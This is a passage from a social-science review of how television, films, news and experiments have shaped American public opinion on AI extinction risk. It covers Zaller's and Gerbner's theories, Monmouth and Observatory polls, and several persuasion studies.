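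Zaller's first two stages also imply that a warning will move some people more than others. Suppose people who ignore the news have a 20% chance of taking in a warning about AI and a 90% chance of accepting it if they do. For people who follow politics closely, whose predispositions in this example conflict with the warning, the chances are 95% and 20%. For those in between, they are 60% and 60%. Multiplying the two chances shows that 18% of the inattentive, 19% of the attentive and 36% of those in between end up with the new consideration. The middle group changes most because most inattentive people miss the warning and most attentive people reject it.

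When two campaigns of similar strength compete, Zaller expects opinion to polarise along party lines, most of all among the best informed, according to *The RAS Model*, which tests his theory on such a contest. People on each side hear both campaigns but accept only the messages that suit them. Average opinion may barely move even though many individuals have become more certain, which is one way that heavy coverage could fail to show up in a national poll.

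The model also gives some support to the view that first encounters matter most. When the parties have not taken sides on a subject, few people can tell which messages conflict with their politics, so most have little basis for resisting any of them. A new consideration will also change the answer of someone who holds only two much more than that of someone who holds fifty. To argue that effects on AI opinion fade, a follower of Zaller has to rely mainly on the model's last stage and on the steady arrival of new messages. In the later *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller maintains that the core of the model is sound but writes that the book overstated the importance of survey answers that elites can induce and understated the importance of opinions that elites cannot easily shape.

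Bennett and Iyengar give another reason to expect small effects today. Audiences for a few national channels have split into many smaller ones, and people with more choice tend to pick material they already agree with. A message is therefore unlikely to change many opinions, because most of the people who hear it already agree.

### Repetition matters and single programmes do not

George Gerbner, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, thought researchers should study the effect of television as a whole over many years instead of the effect of a single programme. From the late 1960s his team recorded what American television showed, especially how much violence, and compared this with what viewers believed about the world. He built cultivation theory on this work.

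Gerbner's cultivation theory begins with the observation that programmes that seem quite different share the same patterns. In Gerbner's day, violence was far more common on television than in life, in police dramas and cartoons alike, so people who watched for several hours a day saw these patterns whatever they chose. Gerbner argued that, over the years, they came to treat the patterns as a rough picture of the world. When his team asked people about matters such as their own chance of becoming involved in violence, heavy viewers tended to give answers closer to the television world than light viewers did. He called this the "mean world syndrome", although no programme had told these viewers that the world was mean or tried to persuade them of it.

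Gerbner's team later added two refinements. "Mainstreaming" means heavy viewing makes people from different backgrounds more alike in outlook, because they spend so much time with the same stories. "Resonance" means television has more influence on people whose own lives match what it shows, such as residents of a high-crime neighbourhood who also watch a lot of crime drama. The differences between heavy and light viewers were usually small. Gerbner and his colleagues argued that small differences can matter, just as a change of a few degrees in average temperature can bring on an ice age, and that even light viewers live among people who watch a great deal.

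A cultivation theorist would look for the origins of opinion on AI well before Winfrey's special. Philip Trippenbach and colleagues note in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that *The Terminator*, *The Matrix*, *Westworld* and *Ex Machina* gave audiences an idea of what losing control of machines would be like. They add that such films also teach people to associate the danger with killer robots and heroes, which makes serious debate sound like a film plot. Both effects fit Gerbner's theory. Decades of films about hostile machines may have made it seem natural that AI would turn on people, and also natural to treat the idea as entertainment. On this view, one hour on ABC changes very little, but a few years in which every drama, news bulletin and comedy routine treats AI as dangerous could change what people take for granted.

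Some AI safety advocates also believe in repetition, but as a more deliberate strategy. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French organisation CeSIA, argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that "repetition is how anyone actually gets convinced". He focuses mainly on policymakers, whom he sorts into four stages: aware that serious people see a problem, convinced of it, pushing for action, and pushing for action even when it hurts them. He points to research in which ten-minute conversations on voters' doorsteps shifted attitudes only slightly. If personal conversations achieve so little, he reasons, a half-hour meeting with a minister's busy chief of staff will achieve almost nothing.

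Segerie recommends that several people raise the same problem independently. He says he often ignores a problem himself until a second, unconnected source brings it up. He complains that funders of AI safety work treat this as duplication because they judge it by the standards of research, where novelty matters most. As an indication of what officials now hear repeatedly, he reports that his team found "cyber" in 518 of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Segerie discloses that he runs an organisation that does the kind of advocacy he recommends.

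Gerbner's process does not require programmes to make an argument or their makers to agree. Segerie wants people to hear the same explicit claim from sources they regard as separate. Gerbner would count ten documentaries with the same two guests, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, as ten exposures, but Segerie might count them as little more than one.

Self-selection weakens the evidence for cultivation, since heavy viewers may be older, poorer or more often at home, and any of these could make them more fearful. An experimenter can't easily solve this by assigning people to thirty years of viewing. Gerbner's supporters can fairly say that a single-session experiment does not test their theory, but this also means that a disappointing result can't count against it.

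### Events, experience and values come first

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work on public campaigns, begin by asking why, as of November 2025, warnings that AI could cause human extinction had produced no mass movement and little sign of greater public interest in regulating AI. Prominent scientists and executives have repeatedly made these warnings since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and newspapers and broadcasters all over the world have reported them. Polls also find most people concerned when asked.

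They explain this with three features of human psychology. People defend themselves against reminders of their own death, often by dismissing the message and holding on to what they already believe. They underestimate compounding growth, so a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development feels unrealistic. And they engage poorly with anything they can't relate to their own lives, which is especially hard with an AI takeover because it has no precedent. Even a well-made, widely watched documentary about extinction would run into all three problems.

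The same psychology makes some harms very good at holding attention. People judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, and they remember things better when they can relate them to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues illustrate this with internet searches for "AI extinction", which stayed extremely low through open letters and an international summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported a case every parent could imagine, in which a teenager, Adam Raine, had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

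An obvious counterexample is the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed the aftermath of a nuclear war, also an existential threat. The authors credit the film with an effect on American opinion and policy. They argue that it worked because it drew on experience its audience already had. Nuclear destruction was not abstract to them, since every schoolchild had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of viewers remembered the Second World War.

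People's own use of AI also shapes their opinion of it. A commenter on Ruthenis's post describes a common case in which a manager hears that AI raised some consultants' productivity by 40%, buys the staff a ChatGPT subscription and raises their targets by 40%. When the tool fails, the staff take the blame. They come to dislike AI intensely, and anyone who tells them it is improving fast sounds like their manager. According to the commenter, they often believe both that AI is largely a scam and that companies will use it to get rid of them. These people would weigh a documentary about superintelligence against what they see at work every day.

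People also bring their values and loyalties to what they see in the media. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found women and people on lower incomes more worried about AI than others. They suggest that many people see AI as part of a wider system that isn't working for them, and that richer people are more hopeful because the system has treated them well. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* draws a related lesson from climate change. Climate campaigners spoke in universal terms about children and the planet, but the issue still split the parties, and better programmes would not have prevented this. The post argues that the split happened because the remedies threatened particular industries, which paid to make the issue look left-wing, and because the remedies resembled things the left already wanted.

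People who hold this view disagree about what would move the public. *The current AI strategic landscape* predicts that mass mobilisation probably needs "a breaking event" that upsets existing political alliances, and suggests job loss could be one. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts more weight on people's existing anxieties about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance, which it connects with the fear of losing control.

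A survey of Americans both supports and challenges this view. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) measured how people rated scientists in different fields for qualities such as honesty, prudence and usefulness. In 2025, political ideology explained 2% of the variation in ratings of AI science, compared with 31% for climate science two years earlier. Ideology and choice of news outlets together explained about 7% for AI, compared with 49% for climate. Whether somebody watched Fox News or read science magazines therefore made little difference to how they rated AI science. Existing political values also made little difference, so if values do drive opinion on AI, they were not yet the ones that divide left from right.

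These figures concern trust in AI science rather than AI risk, although respondents gave AI scientists their lowest mark on avoiding unintended consequences. A follower of Gerbner could also explain the figures. If all outlets carry much the same stories about AI, people's choice of outlet will explain little of the difference in their opinions, even if the stories have affected everyone.

The weakness of this view is that it separates events from media. Almost none of the people who searched for AI regulation in August 2025 knew Adam Raine personally, so they must have heard about his death from a news report or from someone who had seen one. Defenders can answer that any competent report of his death would have had a similar effect. This claim can be tested, at least in principle, because if it is true, what a programme covers should matter much more than how, when or by whom it is presented.

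### Where the views part

All four views can be partly true, because one person may be new to the subject while another has argued about it for years. The views differ on six points.

The number of people who have not yet heard that AI could be dangerous matters most to those who stress the first encounter. If nearly everyone has heard it, most first impressions have already formed and the next documentary can do little to change them. A cultivation theorist would say that this has been true since *The Terminator*. The size of the immediate effect also helps distinguish the views, but less than it might seem, because those who think effects fade accept that viewers' answers five minutes after a programme may differ a good deal from their answers the day before.

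Opinions on the host's role vary widely. Kate Forscey of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, treated Winfrey's concern as evidence in itself, concluding in *Oprah's New "Favorite Thing"* (2024), "When Winfrey is worried, we should all be worried." The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, in a reply to Ruthenis, preferred to have leading AI professors appear on trusted channels for as long as possible. For those who think experience drives opinion, a host matters mainly for the size of the audience.

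How much of an effect survives is a separate question from whether the order of messages matters. An impression could last for years and still give way completely to the next strong message. The final question is whether any of this appears in national polls, which combine a programme's effect on its own viewers with the effects of everything else that happened that month.

| | First encounter | Fading effects | Repetition | Events and experience |
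|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Are many people still new to the subject?** | Crucial: programmes can do most while the answer is yes | Newcomers move more, but not for long | Hardly anyone, after decades of fiction | Matters little until AI affects them |
| **How large is the immediate effect?** | Large for newcomers, small for others | Visible, mainly because the message is fresh | Small for any one programme | Small for abstract warnings, larger for concrete harms |
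| **What does a host add?** | Trust or distrust that colours what follows | More viewers and readier acceptance, but no extra staying power | One more voice, most useful if independent | Mostly audience size |
| **How much survives?** | Most of it | Little after some weeks | Little from one exposure, more as exposures add up | Little, unless events keep confirming it |
| **Does order matter?** | Yes, the earlier message wins | If anything, the latest one wins | No, the total amount counts | No, the most relevant message wins |
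| **Does national opinion move?** | Lastingly, while the idea is spreading, and then it settles | In short bumps | In a slow drift, with no jump after a broadcast | After incidents and job losses, with or without a programme |

Some results would fit several of the four views. If an experiment today found that a film about AI risk changed nothing, a believer in first encounters could say that participants had already met the idea before the experiment (pretreatment), and a believer in fading effects could say that films usually change nothing. Researchers could tell these explanations apart only by testing people who had never met the idea. A jump in public concern after Netflix released *AI Gone Wild* would also be ambiguous, because the Hugging Face hack was already in the news and could have caused it.

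## When people first meet the idea that AI is dangerous

Winfrey's special could only set a first impression of AI risk for people who didn't already have one, and few American adults can have been in that position in September 2024. According to the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, the word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which the robots rebel against their masters and destroy them. Writers have retold that story ever since, and polls found a lot of worry about AI years before ChatGPT.

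A film may not count as a first exposure, though. People don't usually leave *The Terminator* thinking they have heard a claim about real computers. Someone could know the plot for thirty years before hearing a guest on ABC describe the danger as a serious possibility.

### Films about hostile machines

Researchers have tested whether decades of killer robots in popular media have made people afraid of robots. They found this effect in some groups, did not find it in others, and in one case found the opposite.

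*The Hollywood robot syndrome* (Sundar, Waddell and Jung, 2016) found the opposite in a survey of 379 adults aged 60 to 86. Participants were asked to name up to three films with a robot in them, then asked how they felt about robots. Those who recalled more films were less anxious, even if the robots they recalled were unfriendly. *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, Penn State's account of the study, lists *The Terminator*, *Wall-E* and *Star Wars* among the most recalled titles.

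This is weak evidence that films calm people down. All 379 participants recalled at least one film, so they couldn't be compared with people who recalled none. People who like robots probably also watch and remember more films about them. The researchers were interested in whether older people would accept robots as helpers and carers, and someone can want a robot that fetches water while still expecting superintelligence to end badly.

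*Great Expectations?* (Horstmann and Krämer, 2019) reports an online study of 433 people. Those who knew fictional robots they saw as bad were more inclined to expect real robots to become a threat to humans. Horstmann and Krämer describe this as an influence of fiction, but people who already expect trouble may simply remember the bad ones more easily.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to an experiment in a study they describe on the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which hit films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, so they had science fiction in mind when asked about the weapons. Neither this nor calling the weapons "killer robots" made a significant difference overall. Only the people who had seen the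 most science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger when they answered the film questions first.

Young and Carpenter suggest that films may have little effect on most people's attitudes. Their experiment can't really settle this, because they could randomise the order of the questions but not who grew up with *The Terminator*. Their null result shows that a reminder of killer robots has little effect on Americans who have known about them since childhood.

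Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a panel study that interviewed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. People who watched more science fiction were no more likely than other people to describe AI as a danger in their own words, and their support for AI did not change any differently. But people who followed technology news nearly every day became more favourable to AI than people who rarely did, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. News coverage of AI was mostly positive at the time.

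Experts have often assumed that stories matter more than this. The Royal Society's report came out of four workshops in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 researchers, journalists, policymakers and others. It criticizes popular portrayals for swinging between extreme hope and extreme fear, and much of the British press for using the Terminator as its standard picture for articles on AI safety. The worry was that false fears would distract people from bias and privacy, or lead to regulation that stifles useful technology. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars in 2020 and found a similar view, that the dominant stories "distract and mislead". Neither project measured how the stories affected audiences, so this evidence consists of informed people's opinions about what other people believe.

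Interviews suggest that science fiction can also influence people who don't think it has, or who haven't seen the films. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23 and all in non-technical subjects. Fifty brought up science fiction unprompted. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight still referred to it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." The student had picked up the plot from jokes, memes and friends.

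Most of the students thought the films contained some truth but wildly exaggerated it. They either didn't expect machine uprisings or thought they were 100 to 200 years away. Yet they could describe a terrible future in detail, while the good futures they described rarely went beyond smart homes and robots that wash the dishes. Films seem to have given them a ready picture of disaster without making them believe in it. Vicsek and Pinter point out that this could undermine attempts to warn people, because a real concern may sound silly if it resembles a film.

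### Worry before ChatGPT

In spring 2015, Monmouth University telephoned 1,005 American adults and asked how worried they were that "machines with artificial intelligence could eventually pose a threat to the existence of ..." Forty-four percent said they were very or somewhat worried. Monmouth University (2023) asked 805 adults the same question in late January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, and 55% said they were very or somewhat worried.

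| | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard the term "artificial intelligence" | 70% | 91% |
| Had heard a lot about recent developments | 12% | 35% |
| Very worried about a threat to human existence | 16% | 25% |
| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% |
| Not too worried | 28% | 28% |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% |
| Expected AI to do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |

The 11-point rise is too large to be explained by chance. Given the polls' margins of error (3.1 and 5.7 points), the true rise was probably between 4 and 18 points. Some of it may come from a change in the questionnaire, because in 2023 interviewers asked about ChatGPT, cheating at school and a federal AI regulator before asking about extinction, and the 2015 poll included none of those subjects.

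The share of people who expect AI to do more harm than good, shown in the last row of the table, has barely changed since 1987, when Cambridge Reports asked the same question and 39% of Americans gave that answer. Most of today's adults therefore grew up among people who already had doubts about AI, whatever they later saw on television.

Oddly, people in the 2015 poll who had heard nothing about recent developments in AI were about as likely to be worried about human existence (47%) as those who had heard a lot (44%). Thirty percent of the whole sample had never heard the term "artificial intelligence". They learned what it meant from the interviewer, who described computers "being able to think for themselves" and then asked, among other things, about armed drones that decide which buildings to attack. After that, a worried answer to the extinction question is hardly surprising. I doubt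 many of these people had a view on it before the call.

### What comes to mind unprompted

The figures are very different when people have to bring up AI themselves. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans to name three possible causes of human extinction, about 6.9% mentioned AI in December 2022 and 12.3% in April 2023. That is a rise of 78%. The Observatory's summary reports growth of 178%, but that is the later figure as a percentage of the earlier one. The April sample was only 350 people, recruited online, so the true share could have been anywhere from about 9% to 16%.

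Brewer and colleagues had found even less in March 2020, when they asked more broadly for the first thing that came to mind about AI. Of the 1,936 people, 554 said something about robots, and only 56, or about 3%, mentioned the end of the world or a machine takeover.

By comparison, many people express concern when a pollster supplies the idea. YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, reported in The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future*, 61% agreed that AI threatened humanity's future. Wording probably explains much of the difference between these totals and Monmouth's 55%, since it is easier to agree that something is a threat than to worry that it will kill everyone.

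Part of the gap between prompted and unprompted answers comes from how the questions were asked. YouGov found that at least four other causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did, so someone who is quite worried about AI could easily fill the Observatory's three lines with nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic. I don't think this explains the whole gap, because at least 80% of the participants in each of the Observatory's April surveys knew of ChatGPT, but only about one in eight named AI when asked about extinction.

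The more important explanation is Zaller's point that people often answer survey questions off the top of their heads. A question about AI and extinction brings the Terminator to mind, so even someone with no settled view can reasonably answer "somewhat worried."

Brewer and colleagues surveyed the same people in March and the autumn of 2020. If two people were alike in age, education, politics and media habits, but one was a point more favourable to AI in March on the five-point scale, the expected gap between them by the autumn was about half a point. Some of that shrinkage comes from the imprecision of any survey question, and the scale measured support for AI research and development, not fear of extinction. Still, people seem to have had leanings that another message could shift.

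Most adults had already met the idea of dangerous AI by 2024, but a programme in 2024 or 2026 could well be the first time they thought about it for more than a minute. Advocates who talk about first impressions usually mean this first longer thought, which polls don't measure. By 2026, around a third of the Observatory's participants named AI unprompted, so the number of people who haven't thought about it at all is probably shrinking fast.

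### Why experiments arrive late

This history is a problem for anyone who wants to measure a first impression. Suppose that hearing for the first time that AI could end humanity raises a person's worry by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and that hearing it again adds only 2. If nobody in an experiment has heard the idea before, the treatment effect is 10 points. If nine in ten have, the average effect is 2.8 points:

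0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

The experimenter has correctly measured the effect of one more message on people today, but the first message may have had a larger effect. A good measure of what each participant had already seen would help correct for this pretreatment.

When a message about AI risk has little effect in a study, one possible explanation is pretreatment, meaning that participants had already heard the message elsewhere. This explanation generally assumes that the effect of the earlier message lasted. If it had worn off completely, participants would be back where they started, and the new message should move them just as far as the old one did. The exception is people who heard the idea once, found it ridiculous and stopped listening. A new message would not move them, even though the old one left them with no lasting worry.

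Earlier exposure also doesn't seem to have stopped people from reacting to further exposure. The science-fiction fans in Young and Carpenter's sample had seen the most killer robots, and they reacted most to a reminder of them. In the Observatory's April 2023 surveys, about 30% to 52% of participants showed greater awareness of AI as an extinction risk immediately after one article or video. I expect pretreatment to be a bigger problem for experiments about whether AI is dangerous than for experiments that explain how people might lose control of it, since films rarely cover this in detail.

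### Meeting AI by using it

People who grew up in the twentieth century saw murderous computers on screen decades before they could talk to a computer themselves. Children who use chatbots for their homework encounter the technology first and the idea that it is dangerous later.

Vicsek and Pinter could observe this change because they interviewed half their students in 2021–22 and the other half in 2024–25. The first group had mostly used assistants like Siri, which several didn't regard as real AI, and relied on films to imagine what AI would become. Many of the second group had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and whether automated decisions are fair. After using the tools, some thought the films were exaggerated. Others found the films more plausible because chatbots could already talk so well, and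 they wondered what would come next.

Using AI doesn't seem to reassure everyone. Walter and colleagues found that Americans' views of AI science and scientists did not improve between 2024 and 2025, even as more of them started using AI tools. Heavy users in Annenberg's survey were less pessimistic, but that may only be because optimists use AI more. And some young people's first experience of AI is a harmful one, as with the 16-year-old at Winfrey's town hall, who learned what a classmate could do with an app from experience rather than from a documentary.

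Views formed at this age would matter a great deal if they were unusually durable. The impressionable-years hypothesis holds that attitudes are most open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, and much more stable afterwards. It comes from research on political attitudes such as party loyalty, and whether it applies to AI is an open question because today's young users are still young.

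The Monmouth polls allow a crude check. The share of 18- to 34-year-olds who had heard a lot about AI rose from 12% in 2015 to 45% in 2023, the biggest increase of any age group. If the young are the easiest to influence, their worry might have changed the most as well. It changed the least:

| Age | Worried in 2015 | Worried in 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 42% | 46% | +4 points |
| 35–54 | 43% | 55% | +12 points |
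| 55 and over | 49% | 61% | +12 points |

I think this is weak evidence. Each age group in the 2023 poll contained only a few hundred people, so the true change could be a rise of 12 rather than 4, or a fall. The two polls also questioned different people. Young people who heard more about AI may have heard more good news along with the bad, which would leave the average unchanged even though individuals' views changed a lot. A proper test would follow the same people from their teens into their thirties.

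Even if the hypothesis is right, it supports the first-encounter view less than it might seem to, because it concerns how old people are when they hear something, not whether they are hearing it for the first time. A 50-year-old who first heard that AI could be dangerous through Winfrey would be well past the impressionable years. A nine-year-old who decides that a chatbot is a friend hasn't reached them yet, and could still change their mind at seventeen.

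## How far one presentation moves opinion on AI risk

Almost everyone a researcher can recruit today has already heard that AI could be dangerous, so experiments measure the effect of one more message. People who have just read or watched a warning about AI tend to rate the danger higher than they did before, or higher than similar people who didn't get the warning. The increase is usually modest, and the largest increases come from studies with no comparison group. Nearly all the researchers took their final measurement within minutes of the message, so their results can't show how long a change lasts.

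### What five headlines can do

The largest experiments are the three that Hoes and Gilardi ran in February, May and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. All the participants lived in the United States, except for half of those in the second experiment, who lived in the United Kingdom. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and the opening lines beneath them in the style of the New York Times, so the groups read about different subjects in much the same voice. The table gives the difference between people who read five headlines about existential risk and people who read none.

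| Participants' judgement | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harms | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause existential harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
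| Immediate harms would be significant | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two differences in the top row and the 0.18 in the third row are clearly more than chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance. At the usual threshold, three or four of 69 tests would look like real effects even if the headlines did nothing. So they also applied a stricter standard that accounts for the number of tests, and the other differences in the table don't meet it.

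A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one step on the five-step scale while the rest stayed where they were. That is a noticeable change for so little reading. But on the ten-point version of the same question, the rise was only about half as large relative to the length of the scale and could be due to chance, so the effect is less certain than the total of 10,800 participants might suggest. The control group also read nothing, so part of the effect could come from reading any news about AI just before answering questions about it.

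### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics of existential-risk warnings argue that they distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fake pornography and misinformation, and that this distraction suits technology companies. Dash made this kind of complaint about the "contrived future scenarios" in Winfrey's special. If the warnings do distract the public, people who have just read about extinction should become less concerned about immediate harms.

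Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that headlines about existential risk distract people from immediate harms. In their first experiment, these headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms too. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where existential headlines lowered readers' ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42, a drop that narrowly missed the stricter standard. In the larger third experiment, the difference was small and in the opposite direction. Participants in every group, including the one that had just read about catastrophe, considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

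Oddly, participants rated the impact of existential and immediate harms, should they happen, about equally. Someone picturing the end of humanity seems unlikely to rate it no worse than misinformation, so many participants may have answered from a general feeling about AI. If so, a headline that made this feeling more negative would raise several kinds of concern at once, which is roughly what happened in the first experiment.

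Surveys of readers cannot test another version of the distraction hypothesis, in which coverage of extinction could push biased software off the agendas of editors and lawmakers without making readers less worried about it. Survey participants can report concern about both risks, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time.

### Tone, detail and wording

Whole articles might move opinion more than headlines do. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes an experiment from a University of Oxford master's dissertation that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or because people lose control of it. The fearful version covered only the dangers, the hopeful one focused on promising efforts to reduce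 them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

The fearful article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one the least. On a seven-point scale, 9% of the fearful article's readers rated existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. With about 300 people in each group, the true difference is probably between 3 and 11 points. The fearful article's readers were also a third as likely as the control group to choose "extremely low". Readers found the fearful article less credible, which reduced its effect.

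After reading any of the three articles, more people wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, which Johanna connects with readers' greater confidence that regulation would work, although the differences between the articles could be chance. But support for a six-month pause in AI development rose most after the fearful article. A film-maker might therefore do best with one kind of film to build support for a halt and another to build support for a regulator.

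Each tone was tested with only one article, as a reader of the results pointed out, so some other feature of the articles could explain a difference between tones. Johanna also calls the work "highly imperfect" and admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

Extra detail seems to affect opinion less than one might expect. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. reports an experiment that Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and reasoning, ran with 403 Americans in October 2025. Participants rated their concern about 16 possible problems. Half saw a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the other half saw the same sentence followed by a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, the longer text described a scenario in which a billion AI systems, each smarter than the smartest human, worked towards one goal, and warned that such systems could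 end all life on earth if they went wrong.

People who read the long descriptions were 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment is too small to support Travis M.'s conclusion that more detail does not meaningfully raise concern. Judging from the published spread of answers, the confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.32, so the effect could be as large as the one Hoes and Gilardi found with headlines. Everyone in the experiment had also just read a one-sentence warning that superintelligence might harm humanity, so the 0.14 measures only what a long description adds to that warning.

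The wording of a warning may matter even less. Winfrey's town hall audience heard that an AI model "thought to itself", and critics often say that such language misleads people about what AI is. The main experiment by Hou and colleagues tested the effect of such language on 718 people. One group read that nobody fully understands how large language models "think and make the decisions they do". Another read the same passage, except that it referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Two more groups read about systems that recommend videos and products, one with human-like language and one without.

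Hou and colleagues analysed the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect. For 12 of 13 outcomes, including loss of control and AI's impact on society, the data favoured no difference between the two kinds of wording. The result for the thirteenth, how competent AI teachers will be, was inconclusive. But in a separate group that read the "Doomsday" packet, the data on AI's impact on society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinion had changed than if it hadn't.

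This suggests that what a text is about has more immediate influence than its style. Years of hearing about AI that "thinks" could still have a cumulative effect, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge and Gerbner would have expected. The study's readers were also unusually attentive. Each received $16.50, and the researchers excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. People half-watching television might absorb less of the substance and more of the style.

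### Asking the same people before and after

The oldest studies of AI messages have no comparison group. Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes ten surveys from December 2022, each of 50 American or Dutch people. Participants read an article or watched a video, such as a 500-word Vox explanation or a CNN segment about Stephen Hawking's fears. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

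In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven more items and 350 Americans. The figures are approximate.

| Item | People whose awareness rose | Rise in average estimate of extinction | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
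| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | not given | 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | 30% | 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | 30% | 8 points | 0.7 |

The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80% of participants who saw an item from The Economist, CNN, CNBC or Time had some trust in that outlet, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the largest rise in participants' estimates of the likelihood of extinction and one of the smallest came from two articles in the same magazine, so trust in the outlet can't be the whole explanation. The items also differed in content. Yudkowsky demanded in his article that the world shut down AI development, while the Fox News video was about the White House's response to other people's concerns.

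Fifty people per item is too few to rank the items. Even the gap in awareness between The Economist and Fox News has a confidence interval of roughly 3 to 41 points. The advantage of video did not clearly recur in 2023. The Fox News video had a larger effect than the Fox News article on estimates of extinction risk, but a slightly smaller effect on concern.

The same participants answered questions about a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the leading model at the time. According to the Existential Risk Observatory, the share who wanted AI companies to pause for at least six months rose from 24% to 39%, and the share who wanted the government to impose a pause rose from 22% to 35%. Support for a voluntary pause was highest, at 54%, after the CNN and CNBC items. In both items, an academic argued for this same pause, so participants who supported it a few minutes later may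 partly have been repeating the recommendation.

The awareness figures have a similar problem, because people can be expected to name AI as a possible cause of extinction just after reading an article on the subject. The Observatory also counted everyone who ranked AI higher the second time as more aware, but put people who ranked it lower in the "no effect" category. If people's answers vary from one moment to the next, this method will show an increase in awareness even when the article has no effect.

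In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Americans estimated, before and after reading one short argument, the chance that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment. Twenty percent raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by 1.3 percentage points, from 24%. Counting only the people who raised their estimate, as the Observatory does, would give a 20% success rate, but that group was only 5 points larger than the group who lowered theirs, a gap that chance could just about explain.

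AI Impacts included a decoy among its eleven arguments. It presented the decoy as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. The decoy was among the three least effective arguments at raising participants' estimates, yet they rated it the third most compelling. With only about 45 people for each argument, the exact ranking means little, and AI Impacts calls the exercise "small and scrappy". Still, the result is a good reason to distrust studies that only ask people how convincing they find a message.

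The Harvard event had a much longer message and a much more interested audience. Kestin and Soares describe a 13-minute talk, 35 minutes of moderated conversation and 13 minutes of questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys in a way that allowed the researchers to match their answers. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment went from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much they said they had heard about the subject before:

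| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

These figures are less precise than they look because people chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. In the middle of the scale, moving up one range therefore counts as 20 points. The 12-point rise among the 15 people in the top row comes from nine people who moved up about one range each, and the fall among experts comes from two people who moved down about one range each.

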